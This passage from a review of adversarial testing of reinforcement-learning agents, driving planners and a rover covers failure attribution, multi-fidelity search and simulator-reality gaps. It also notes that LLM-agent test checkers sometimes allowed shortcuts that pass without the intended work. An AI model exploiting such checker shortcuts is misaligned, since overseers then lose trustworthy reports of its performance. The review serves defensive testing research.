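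Finally, the agent attempts the same task. If the agent fails a task the planner solved, the failure counts as an agent error. If the planner found no solution, the failure counts as an environment error.

Mehta and colleagues tested agents in five environments: a lava grid, three agents that must spread out over three landmarks, the game Flappy Bird, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and a two-legged walker. In each, they compared the ordinary agent with three deliberately damaged versions, one lacking an important input, one with an incomplete reward, and one with both defects. The table shows averages per 10,000 tasks for the four environments where the planner could run.

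| Environment | Solvable tasks | Judged unsolvable | Agent errors, ordinary | Missing input | Incomplete reward | Both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |
| Landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Aircraft | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |

The check matters in the lava grid, where the ordinary agent failed 68% of the tasks and every task it failed was unsolvable. Many tasks were unsolvable because the sampling drew the number of lava tiles uniformly between zero and the number of cells, which made the average grid half lava.

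The damaged lava agents failed 67% of the solvable tasks, and all three had the same number of errors. An agent that can't see lava and one that has no reason to avoid it behave alike, so a black-box test can't show which defect caused the failure. AIProbe separates agent errors from environment errors and leaves the developer to find the defect.

Oddly, the damaged agents made fewer errors than the ordinary one in the aircraft tests. Mehta and colleagues explain that the damaged agents flew faster and covered more distance, which kept them clear of the other aircraft. But the paper reports about 54 failures for the ordinary agent in one comparison, 263 in another and 483 in a third, so these numbers are hard to trust.

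The researchers also compared AIProbe with MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, two programs that repeatedly alter test settings in search of failures. AIProbe found more distinct failures in four environments, including 54 against CureFuzz's 17 for the aircraft and 7,277 against MDPFuzz's 3,125 in Flappy Bird. In the lava grid, CureFuzz found about 214,000 and AIProbe about 6,800. These totals include unsolvable tasks, so they are a poor measure of how well each method finds an agent's faults. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write tasks that the agent would probably fail. The ordinary lava agent failed 8,793 of them, but it had made no errors on solvable grids in the main test, so these failures probably came from impossible grids too.

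### When the planner fails

A working plan proves that a task is solvable, but a search can fail even when such a plan exists. In a separate comparison on 10,000 Flappy Bird tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's planner solved 1,472, classified 817 as unsolvable and ran out of time on 7,711. Breadth-first search could prove only 20 tasks unsolvable within the same limit. Nearly all of the planner's 817 "unsolvable" results therefore depend on a search that samples action sequences at random and stops at a fixed depth.

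In the main Flappy Bird test, the ordinary agent failed about 8,000 tasks, and AIProbe assigned a cause to only about 1,200 of them. A tester should report the rest as undecided. For the two-legged walker, the planner could not assign a cause to any of the 7,880 failures, because the physics engine does not always give the same result for the same actions.

Chance also makes solvability a matter of degree. In the three-cell corridor described earlier, the best adversary catches the agent in 51% of runs, and the agent reaches the goal in the other 49%. No agent with the same slips could reach the goal more often against that adversary. But one that stopped at A after slipping on its first move would reach the goal just as often and collide in only 21% of runs. The agent could therefore have avoided 30 of the 51 percentage points of collisions without reaching the goal less often, while the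 other 21 come with trying to cross.

A planner that learns by trial and error in the simulator also has an unfair advantage over the agent. Suppose a maze has two identical doors with an invisible trap behind one. The planner can try both and will report a safe route, but an agent that sees only the doors has to guess. AIProbe would record each wrong guess as an agent error. A fairer comparison would use a planner limited to the agent's observations, though such a planner is harder to build.

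Some checks need no planner. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that counts a bug when an agent solves a task but fails an easier version of it. The agent's success on the harder task shows that the easier one is solvable. *Gimitest* (2026) applied this check to an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart, making tasks easier by starting the pole closer to upright, and found over 100 such bugs. The check misses any fault that makes the agent fail both versions. It also depends on the second task being easier, and whether it is isn't always obvious. If a pole leans left while swinging back to the right, starting it closer to upright may make it overshoot.

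Another check, from *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020), rewinds the simulation from a collision by roughly a driver's reaction time. It then resumes with different planner settings for the car under test, or hands control of that car to a separate policy trained to avoid collisions. The other cars keep their decision rules and can react to the change. If the car now escapes, the crash was avoidable. The short rewind keeps the scenario close to the original, but it can miss earlier mistakes. A car that enters a blind junction too fast may be unable to avoid a crash in the last second, even though it could easily have slowed down five seconds earlier.

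### Keeping the adversary within the rules

A solvable task can still give an unfair result if the adversary behaves in ways the test should not allow. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden raised this problem early on in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020). They noted that an earlier adversary had learned to hit the car under test from behind at high speed, which would be the adversary's fault on a real road. They also objected that pedestrians would be to blame for most of the collisions in the crosswalk tests by Koren and colleagues.

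To solve this, they had the adversary drive the lead car on a straight highway, with limits on its speed and acceleration. A neural network controlled the car behind and was meant to keep it two seconds back. They tested one network trained to imitate driving examples and another trained by reinforcement learning. Each entry in the table comes from five training runs of 2,500 drives, and a drive lasted five minutes unless the cars collided.

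| Lead car's speed range | Drives ending in collision, imitation | Drives ending in collision, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 19.5% | 0% |
| 12–35 m/s | 25.8% | 0.08% |
| 12–30 m/s | 32.0% | 0% |
| 17–35 m/s | 12.6% | 0.05% |

The imitation network crashed 11,227 times in total and the other network 16 times. In earlier ten-hour tests with hand-designed manoeuvres, neither had crashed, and the imitation network had looked safer because it stayed at least 24 m from the lead car, while the other came within 8 m. The adversary exposed a fault in the imitation network, which kept accelerating to close a gap of more than two seconds even while the lead car was braking.

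Kuutti and colleagues did not check whether the follower could have avoided each crash, but the limits in their simulation make it likely that it could. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m apart, and the lead car brakes to 17 m/s at the maximum rate of 6 m/s². On the most slippery road tested, the follower can brake at about 3.9 m/s². Even if it takes a second to react, the gap shrinks by only about 20 m.

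*Dynasto* builds a similar restriction into the adversary's reward. A car under test shares a simulated two-lane highway with one adversarial car, which can change lanes, speed up or slow down. In the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a} + v_f\tau + d_{\min}$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $a$ is their maximum braking of 5 m/s², $\tau$ is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and $d_{\min}$ is 5 m. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 m. If the leading car is doing only 20 m/s, it is 32.5 m.

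A collision is invalid if the adversary cut in too close to the car under test, braked too close in front of it, or accelerated behind it in the same lane. The adversary gets 30 points for a valid collision. For an invalid one, it loses a point for every 5 m by which it violated the safe distance. At each step it also gets up to one point for being closer than the safe distance, which guides it towards a collision.

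After training, a genetic algorithm searches for new starting positions, lanes and speeds by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. The adversary replays its recorded actions from each new start, while the car under test chooses its actions anew. Each method was allowed 4,000 tests against each of two driving controllers. An adversary rewarded for every collision found fewer valid failures than a plain search over fixed action sequences, even though only the adversary could react to the other car. When rewarded only for valid collisions, the adversary found more than the plain search, and adding the search over starting conditions raised the number of valid failures by another 60–70%. The roughly 200 distinct failures per controller fell into about 12 types, including changing lanes into a neighbouring car and failing to brake behind a slowing one.

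The rule can wrongly count a collision as valid or as invalid. It allows a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, which is short. Allowing a full second would raise the safe distance at 25 m/s from 10 m to 30 m, so some "valid" collisions may be unavoidable for a car with slower sensors. The rule also applies to the whole run before the crash, so if the adversary once accelerated behind the car under test, a later collision is invalid even if the car under test caused it. The developers adjusted the rules using 50 hand-labelled scenarios. The simulator is two-dimensional and has only two cars.

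Other driving studies define fault differently. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) assigns fault by the type of contact. A stationary car is not at fault, a car hit from behind is at fault only if it was changing lanes, and contact with a pedestrian is always the car's fault. These rules are easy to apply but don't measure whether the car could have avoided the crash. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if the car had 5 m of free space to the side or enough room to stop at any sampled moment shortly before the crash. By this measure, 24% of the collisions from ChatScene, an existing scenario generator, were avoidable, compared with 40% of those from the paper's own method in the same setup. Both shares may be too high because the stopping distance allows no time to react. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) judges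 collisions against the behaviour of a reference driver and argues that mixing avoidable and unavoidable crashes undermines a test's conclusions.

### Testing whether a failure recurs

When a language-model agent fails to edit code or fill in a spreadsheet correctly, the fault may again lie with the agent or the task, but it may also lie with the program that checks the result. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds small software environments to find out why such agents fail. Each environment has an instruction, a checker that tests whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution that shows success is possible, as AIProbe's planner does.

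Before an agent is tested, two controls check that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate language model then reads the instruction and the checker to look for mismatches. Over 1,451 rounds of building environments, the controls rejected 349 candidates and this model rejected another 638, more than half of those that had passed the controls. In 565 rounds the model found a shortcut that would earn a pass without the intended work, and in 255 it found that the checker required something missing from the instruction.

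When Huang and colleagues examined 20 accepted environments by hand, they still found defects in six. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had an unclear output format. Because the sample is small, the true share of defective environments could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. They also re-ran the reference solutions in nine environments that every agent had failed, and all nine passed. This shows that the checkers in those environments don't reject everything, but it doesn't prove that an agent could have succeeded, because a reference solution may use information that the instruction leaves out. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a set of tests for scoring programs, which detected 56 of 63 planted defects, counting six unresolved cases as misses.

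After a failure, a language model proposes an explanation, for example that the agent computes a result but stops before saving the required file. ProbeAgent then builds *sibling environments*, which keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or output format. A spreadsheet task might become a database task that still requires a saved file. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and the error counts as recurring in that sibling if it appears in at least one attempt. ProbeAgent labels the error agent behaviour if there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them.

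The study covered 22 pairings of a language model with the software that runs it, and collected 1,244 explained failures. Of the 239 explanations proposed for testing, 119 reached the sibling tests.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but under two thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

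Only 20 of the 94 explanations with enough siblings met the standard for agent behaviour. A plausible account of a single failed run is therefore weak evidence of a general fault. But a failure that doesn't recur may still be the agent's fault. An error that occurs in one attempt out of ten has a 39% chance of never appearing in nine attempts across three siblings. The explanation may also be wrong, or the siblings may no longer contain the real trigger.

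A failure's recurrence across sibling tasks doesn't by itself identify the cause. An agent that never saves files will fail every sibling that requires a saved file, whether or not the suspected trigger is present. To show that the trigger matters, a tester would also need matched tasks without it, which ProbeAgent's sibling test does not include.

### From a failure to a repair

Together, these studies support a procedure for handling a failure: replaying it, confirming that success was possible, reducing the scenario to what is needed to reproduce the failure, varying the scenario, and retesting after the repair. No single study carries out all five steps, and the evidence differs from step to step.

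Replay is straightforward in a simulator that gives the same result every time. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stores each test as a starting state and a key that fixes all the simulator's random events. It also has the agent always take its most probable action, which can hide faults. An agent that steps into lava 5% of the time would never do so in such a test. When the agent has to stay random, the tester should repeat the run and report a failure rate. In repeated runs on five fixed environments, Huang and colleagues measured failure rates from 4 out of 18 for the best agent to 17 out of 18 for the worst. The best agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

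Confirming that success was possible has the strongest support, since it reversed the verdict on all of the ordinary lava agent's failures.

There is much less work on reducing a failing scenario to a simpler one. A tester can remove one wall or disturbance at a time, rerun the test, and keep the removal if the agent still fails. Agents still failed in the mazes after many walls were removed, which suggests that this can work. In the road scene with the crossing pedestrian, replacing an unnecessary acceleration with a steady step also makes the sequence much more probable. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) comes close to automating reduction. It replaces some of an agent's decisions with a default action, such as repeating the previous move, to find out which decisions affect the outcome. But this shortens the list of decisions to examine without simplifying the scenario.

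ProbeAgent's siblings and *Dynasto*'s new starting conditions both provide direct evidence that varying a failure is useful. Siblings test whether an explanation holds in other settings, while new starting conditions show how widely the same attack works.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) offers some evidence that bugs found in testing can help repair an agent. It regularly tested the agent during training and used the states where it found bugs as new starting points. It then compared the highest-scoring agent from each of ten such training runs with one from ordinary training. The agent trained from those states had fewer bugs in seven comparisons and a higher reward in nine. But as the repairs to KataGo and the humanoid runner showed, a retest should include a search for new attacks and some ordinary tasks as well as the old failure.

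## From toy environments to detailed simulators

Three things might carry over from a toy environment to a more realistic one. The search method may work in both, a particular failure found in one may also occur in the other, and the failure rate may be similar. Evidence that one of these carries over is only weak evidence that the others do.

*Fidelity* is how accurately a simulator reproduces chosen properties of the real system, such as braking or sensor readings. Detailed simulators are slow, so *multi-fidelity search* uses a faster, less detailed one to help decide what to run in a detailed simulator.

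### A grid with and without puddles

In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Jared Beard and Ali Baheri tested this idea on the 4×4 grid. An adversary tries to collide with the system under test or block its way, while that system always takes the nearest unobstructed step towards its goal. Both agents can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right, and some cells contain puddles. In the accurate simulator, an agent in a puddle reaches the cell it chose with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays where it is. The simpler simulator leaves this effect out.

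Any path that is possible in the simple simulator is also possible in the accurate one, because moves out of puddles sometimes succeed, but its probability can be very different. If a collision depends on three moves out of puddles, each at the right time, it is certain in the simple simulator but has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%, in the accurate one. Puddles also create failures that can't happen in the simple simulator. Suppose the system under test is in a puddle and the adversary is four dry cells away. There is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that the system is still there when the adversary arrives, whereas in the simple simulator it would have left on its first move.

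The adversary gets 50 points for a failure and loses 25 if the system under test reaches its goal. It also loses 5 points when it is in a puddle, and more points based on its distance from the system under test.

The search begins in the fast simulator. It counts how often it has tried each disturbance in each state, and treats the outcome as known once it has enough samples. Value iteration then finds the best adversary given the samples so far. After 10 known combinations of state and disturbance in a row, the search moves to the accurate simulator. It returns to the fast simulator, where exploring takes less computation, after five unknown combinations in a row if the current one is also unknown in the fast simulator.

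Information moves in both directions. Results for a combination in the accurate simulator replace the simpler simulator's estimate for it, so later planning for runs in the simpler simulator takes those puddles into account. Estimates from the simpler simulator also guide the accurate one, provided the values computed for the two differ by no more than a tolerance, which Beard and Baheri set at 1,250. Since the largest reward is 50 and a run lasts at most 20 steps, this condition probably never ruled anything out.

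Another change was meant to stop the search from repeating itself. Once the search has every step of a path, it finds the step where the best disturbance beats the second best by the most. It then lowers the reward at that step and plans again, which pushes it towards other paths.

For each of five sizes of the reward reduction, Beard and Baheri ran 25 trials with both simulators and 25 with only the accurate one. Each trial had a random starting position and up to 1,000 iterations. They removed starts that were already failures or obviously could not lead to one. Early on, the search with two simulators found up to about six times as many failures per sample as the search with one. This advantage disappeared after the searches converged, when both were collecting samples from the accurate simulator at about the same rate. The largest reward reduction, 5 points, increased the number of failures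 found by up to 15%.

The early gain matters more than the later tie if the full-size problem is too large for a search to converge. But the grid is a favourable test because its simplified simulator is exactly right everywhere except in the puddles, whereas a simplified road simulator is usually a little wrong everywhere. The grid also shows a reduction only in the number of samples, because a 4×4 grid with puddles takes hardly longer to run than one without.

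Beard and Baheri report that their program handles only discrete states and moves, and that value iteration is slow enough to restrict both the size of the grid and the number of trials. A later paper, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024), instead uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results, to choose both the next test and the simulator to run it in. In several standard control tasks, this method found failures with less computing than the same kind of search using only the most accurate simulator.

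### Working back from the end of a failure

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) transfers information only from a fast, low-fidelity simulator to a detailed one. The method uses the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen developed to learn a difficult video game from a single recorded demonstration. A failure found in the low-fidelity simulator serves as the demonstration.

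Ordinary adaptive stress testing first finds a failing path in the fast, simple simulator. The tester replays the path's disturbances in the detailed simulator to get the matching states, then trains an adversary from a point 10 steps before the end. A collision should be close by, so the adversary is likely to cause one. Once a batch of runs contains a failure, the tester moves the starting point back four steps. The adversary has already learned to cause a failure from the later point, so it mainly has to learn the steps in between. On a 50-step path, the starting points would be steps 40, 36, 32 and so on, back to the beginning.

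The adversary's choices are partly random during training, so it can depart from the original path and find a similar failure if the original one doesn't occur in the detailed simulator.

Sometimes a failure found in the simpler simulator has no similar failure in the detailed one. Suppose the simpler simulator leaves out the car's tracker, which smooths its measurements of a pedestrian's position. One badly wrong reading may then make the car misjudge where the pedestrian is and crash, while the same reading has almost no effect once the tracker is on. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer call this a spurious failure. They limit the training at each starting point, and if the adversary reaches the limit without causing a failure, they move the start back anyway to give it more time steps. If this happens five times in a row, they reject the original failure and try another from the simpler simulator.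 Many rejections should come early, when runs cover only the last part of the path and take little computation.

This rule can also reject a real failure that the adversary didn't find in time. The five case studies don't show how often that happens, because each ended with a failure in the detailed simulator.

All five used a pedestrian at a crosswalk and a car that follows the intelligent driver model. In four of them, the researchers made their own low-compute and detailed versions of the same scene. The table shows the number of simulator steps until the first failure.

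| What the cheap version simplifies | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Same, starting from the cheap adversary's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No tracker | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
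| No simulated lidar (laser range sensor) | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

With a new network, the backward algorithm saved 56% to 95% of the steps in the detailed simulator. Starting from the network trained in the simple simulator saved more in these tests, but in other attempts it found no failure where a new network did. The researchers suspect that the old network had stopped exploring. They couldn't reuse the old network in the lidar test because the simple and detailed versions have different disturbances.

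These savings don't count steps in the simple simulator. In the tracker test with a new network, the method saved 26,200 detailed steps but used 112,000 simple ones, so it saves time only if a detailed step takes more than about four times as long as a simple one. In the lidar test, it would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

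The fifth case study used DriveSim, a detailed industrial simulator made by Nvidia. After 265,450 steps in a simpler, faster simulator, the backward algorithm found a failure in DriveSim in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At about nine seconds per step, a direct search of 44,800 steps, as in the first test, would have taken more than four days. But nobody ran a direct search in DriveSim, so the time saved is unknown. The car used the same simple driver model as before, so this is evidence that the search can work with a detailed simulator, but not that it can find faults in a commercial driving system.

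In the four case studies that included a direct search, the failures found by the backward algorithm were also more likely under the disturbance model than those found by the direct search. But Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer warn against using the method to estimate a failure rate. A search that starts from failures found in a simpler simulator may miss those that exist only in the detailed one, so the estimate could be much too low.

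### When two simulators disagree

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one to see how often failures occur in only one of them. The two driving systems they tested, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, also run on real research vehicles. The simple simulators gave the systems the exact positions of other road users and used simplified vehicle physics.

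The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching scenarios had no failure, and only 1.7% of all scenarios produced a failure in both simulators. When the results differed, the failure was usually in the detailed simulator.

Two simulators can agree at a high rate by chance when most runs are safe. If two unrelated simulators each produced a failure in one scenario out of eight, they would agree on 78% of scenarios but both produce a failure in only 1.6%. Overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a failure in one simulator will also occur in the other.

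Sorokin and colleagues used the paired runs to train a program that predicts whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. Their search, SimFusion, uses the faster simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80% and the detailed one otherwise. They compared it with searches that used only one simulator, giving each the same amount of time. The table shows the average number of failures, over six searches, that also occurred in the detailed simulator.

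| Scenario | Hours per search | Cheap only | Detailed only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 2.5 | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 6 | 6 | 16 | 44 |

In the cut-in scenario, 3,675 tests in the simpler simulator did not produce a single failure that held up in the detailed one. The backward algorithm had much more success with failures from a simpler simulator, but the two methods use those failures differently. Sorokin and colleagues reran the same scenario unchanged, while the backward algorithm lets the adversary adjust its path and needed only one useful failure per case study.

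Most of SimFusion's benefit may come from simply mixing the two simulators, rather than from predicting when they will agree. SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random. Based on the averages in the table, random choice would keep about 70% of SimFusion's gain over using only the detailed simulator.

The prediction also misses some failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the sampled pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the highway ones failed.

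*MultiDrive* (2025), which introduces the software that kept the FrenetiX scenarios matched across simulators, also reports critical discrepancies between simple and detailed simulation, particularly when vehicles interact. When other cars are nearby, a small error in the test vehicle's speed can change which car goes first and alter the rest of the scenario.

Even a single simulator can give conflicting results at different levels of detail. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation a driving simulator needed by updating its world less often. The standard search relied too much on these low-detail runs at first and settled on misleading scenarios. The researchers fixed this by running a set share of tests at full detail, and they report that their search was up to 16.8%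 more efficient than one that always used full detail.

### A commercial truck planner

The studies so far used simple or research driving systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Hailey Warner and colleagues applied AST and diffusion-based sampling to the planner of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They connected both methods to a commercial simulator without modifying the planning software. In the test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway, and the adversary added an error to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position at every step.

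The disturbance model is a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows with distance. For a vehicle 50 m ahead, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 m. Warner and colleagues treat this noise as an upper bound, not a measurement of real sensors, and argue that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor with smaller errors.

That argument is weaker than it sounds because the model draws each error independently. If the truck averages 25 readings, independent errors of 2 m shrink to about 0.4 m, while a constant error of 1 m stays at 1 m. A sensor with smaller errors can therefore be more dangerous if its errors all point the same way.

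In the initial random trials, the intelligent driver model, a simple rule that many academic studies use, crashed 40.1% of the time. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 episodes. By the rule of three, the planner's collision rate for this manoeuvre and this noise is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. The two search methods then each had 1,000 episodes for training and 300 for evaluation.

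| | Random noise | AST | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation episodes | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Episodes ending in collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise in collisions | No collisions | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared collision speed | No collisions | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | No collisions | $0.023 | $0.518 |

Both searches choose their noise to cause collisions, so their collision rates are not failure rates. With the same truck and manoeuvre, AST's collision rate ranged from 3% to 100% across the training settings Warner and colleagues tried. The random trials cover one hazardous manoeuvre with assumed noise, so even they don't give a failure rate for real roads. Estimating the failure rate for that manoeuvre from the searches' collisions would require importance sampling.

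Warner and colleagues found the settings by trying 15 combinations for 300 episodes each. This search took 4,500 episodes, more than twice as many as the random trials, so the figure of "300 episodes" for finding collisions doesn't cover the whole search. A developer who tests the truck repeatedly could reuse the settings across many tests.

AST's collisions were much less likely than those from diffusion-based sampling, although AST is meant to find the most likely failure. The average log-probabilities differ by about 1,380, which for two sequences of equal length is a probability ratio of about 10⁵⁹⁹. The cause is probably the penalty of at least 5,000 points for an episode without a collision, which was large enough to make improbable noise worth adding. In the trials of different settings, lowering this penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 points raised the average log-probability from −5,360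 to −2,124 but cut the collision rate from 96% to 72%.

Warner and colleagues also conclude that diffusion-based sampling found more varied failures. This fits the earlier tests on the Moon lander, but the evidence here is thin. They report no diversity score, and diffusion found only nine collisions in the 300 evaluation episodes. The diffusion network also learned from only 1,000 episodes, compared with 100,000 for the lander.

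### Which truck collisions were avoidable?

Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine collisions unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², its physical limit. They counted the other five as planner failures. Another ten episodes were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. With only nine collisions, the true share of unavoidable ones could be from about 14% to 79%.

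The braking test also depends on when the tester applies it. If one vehicle approaches another from directly behind at a relative speed $v$, and the gap is $d$, the deceleration needed to avoid contact is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

At the average squared collision speed of 115 m²/s², the deceleration needed to stop in time exceeds 7 m/s² once the gap falls below about 8 m, so any straight-line crash at that speed would look unavoidable just before impact. On average, the truck passed this braking limit 0.23 seconds before the collision, and the near-miss warning came 2.24 seconds before. Some of the four crashes might have been avoidable if the truck had braked during the two seconds in between. Rewinding these runs, as Nishiyama and colleagues did with simulated cars, could show whether they were.

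### Grouping failures by their noise

To make AST's collisions easier to study, Warner and colleagues grouped them with *principal component analysis* (PCA). Each failure is a long list of errors, one for each step and direction. PCA finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among the lists. If the failures differed only in the strength of a leftward error just before impact, one number would describe each of them. Real failures need more numbers, one for each pattern included.

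They applied PCA to 300 AST failures and clustered the results into three groups. They converted the centre of each group back into a full sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Adding these sequences to the truck's measurements caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The patterns were strongest just before impact, which suggests that errors at that point matter most.

The groups leave out a lot of detail. For errors along the road, the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation. Grouping by noise is also different from grouping by cause, since two different sequences of errors may expose the same fault in the planner. A leftward error was needed to cause the collision, but the sequences also contained an earlier rightward error that served no purpose, which reflects AST more than the truck. And because the analysis covered only failures that AST found,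 the groups omit any kind of failure it missed.

When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 m closer or farther away, the trained adversary still caused a collision in all 100 episodes at each distance. The failure therefore carries over to similar scenes in the same simulator. Warner and colleagues did not examine the reality gap, which would require physical tests.

### Methods, failures and rates

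There is fairly good evidence that search methods carry over from toy environments to detailed simulators. AST used the same basic loop on a simple crosswalk, DriveSim and a commercial truck planner, and it still found failures. It needed new settings, though, and for the truck planner the choice of settings could change the collision rate from 3% to 100%. There is less evidence for Beard and Baheri's method, which they tested only on the puddle grid.

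Individual failures carry over less reliably from simple simulators to detailed ones. The backward algorithm shows that a failure in a simple simulator can lead to one in a detailed simulator if the adversary is free to adjust it, while SimFusion's cut-in tests show that an unchanged scenario may not fail again. A tester should therefore rerun a failure from the simple simulator in the detailed one before reporting it.

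None of these studies compared failure rates by drawing random scenarios from one disturbance model and running them in both simulators. Such a comparison could use the identity

$$P_{\text{detailed}} = P_{\text{cheap}} + P(\text{fails only in detailed}) - P(\text{fails only in cheap})$$

A tester could measure $P_{\text{cheap}}$ with millions of fast runs, then use a smaller number of paired runs to estimate the correction. Suppose the failure rate is 1% in both simulators. If nine tenths of the failures are shared, the simulators disagree in 0.2% of runs, and this method needs about a fifth as many detailed runs as direct testing. If only one tenth are shared, the simulators disagree in 1.8% of runs, and the method needs almost twice as many detailed runs as direct testing. In the scenarios that Sorokin and colleagues ran, disagreements were more than ten times as common as shared failures,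 so the fast simulators would have been a poor starting point for estimating the failure rate in detailed simulation.

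## From simulation to physical vehicles and robots

None of the comparisons between simple and detailed simulators involved a physical machine. Even a detailed simulator only approximates the road, the sensors and the vehicle. Someone has to run the scenario on the physical vehicle or robot before a developer can treat a simulated failure as a failure of the real system.

### False alarms and false confidence

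*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, uses the terms *false alarm* and *false confidence* for two kinds of mismatch between simulated and physical tests. A false alarm is a failure that occurs in simulation but not in the corresponding physical test, and it sends engineers to repair something that isn't broken. False confidence arises when a scenario is safe in simulation but leads to a failure in the physical test, so a real fault is left in place.

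| Simulation | Physical test | Result | Effect on the simulator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Confirmed failure | Raises precision and recall |
| Fails | Safe | False alarm | Lowers precision |
| Safe | Fails | False confidence | Lowers recall |
| Safe | Safe | Confirmed safe run | Changes neither |

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also occur physically, and recall is the share of physical failures that also occurred in simulation:

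$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{confirmed failures}}{\text{confirmed failures} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{confirmed failures}}{\text{confirmed failures} + \text{cases of false confidence}}$$

A tester can measure precision by repeating only the simulated failures on the physical system. Measuring recall also requires physical runs of scenarios that were safe in simulation. These runs are easy to skip because nothing went wrong in the simulation, but without them a tester can't detect false confidence, where a scenario is safe in simulation but fails on the physical system.

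Some disagreements between simulation and the robot are due to chance. Suppose a scenario ends in failure half the time in both. A single simulated run and a single physical run will then have different outcomes half the time, even though the simulator is accurate. Only repeated runs can distinguish chance disagreements from a fault in the simulator.

### Noise in a rover's camera

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tests a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network trained on 16,048 images converts each camera image into a forward speed and a turning speed. The adversary adds noise to parts of the image, and the rover fails if it leaves the track.

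The researchers grouped the images by their appearance and by the rover's speed and turning, because two similar views can require different turns. They took one image from each of the 51 groups and applied integrated gradients, a technique that scores how much each pixel affects a network's output. They added up the scores over the 51 images to map which parts of the image most affect the steering. This method requires access to the inside of the network, so it is not black-box testing.

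An evolutionary search then builds patterns of noise. A pattern has at most ten circles, each with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, and covers less than 10% of the image. At each of 1,000 steps, the search takes a pattern from an archive and adds, removes, moves or resizes a circle. It favours places where the map shows a strong effect on steering. It applies the new pattern to all 51 images and measures the average change in the network's output and the number of altered pixels. A pattern stays in the archive only if no other pattern does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The archive holds up to 20 patterns, and 30 separate searches produced 600 patterns in total.

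A pattern that changes the steering on still images may not drive the rover off the track, because the rover can correct itself a moment later. Sohail and colleagues therefore ran every pattern twice in Gazebo, a robot simulator. In the median search with the map, 70% of the patterns made the rover leave the track, compared with 57.5% without the map and 50% when the search fitted each pattern to a single image. The gain from using the map was statistically significant, but the gain from using many images without it was not.

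The search has no disturbance model, so the 70% is not an estimate of how often ordinary camera noise would make the rover fail.

### Sixty patterns on the physical rover

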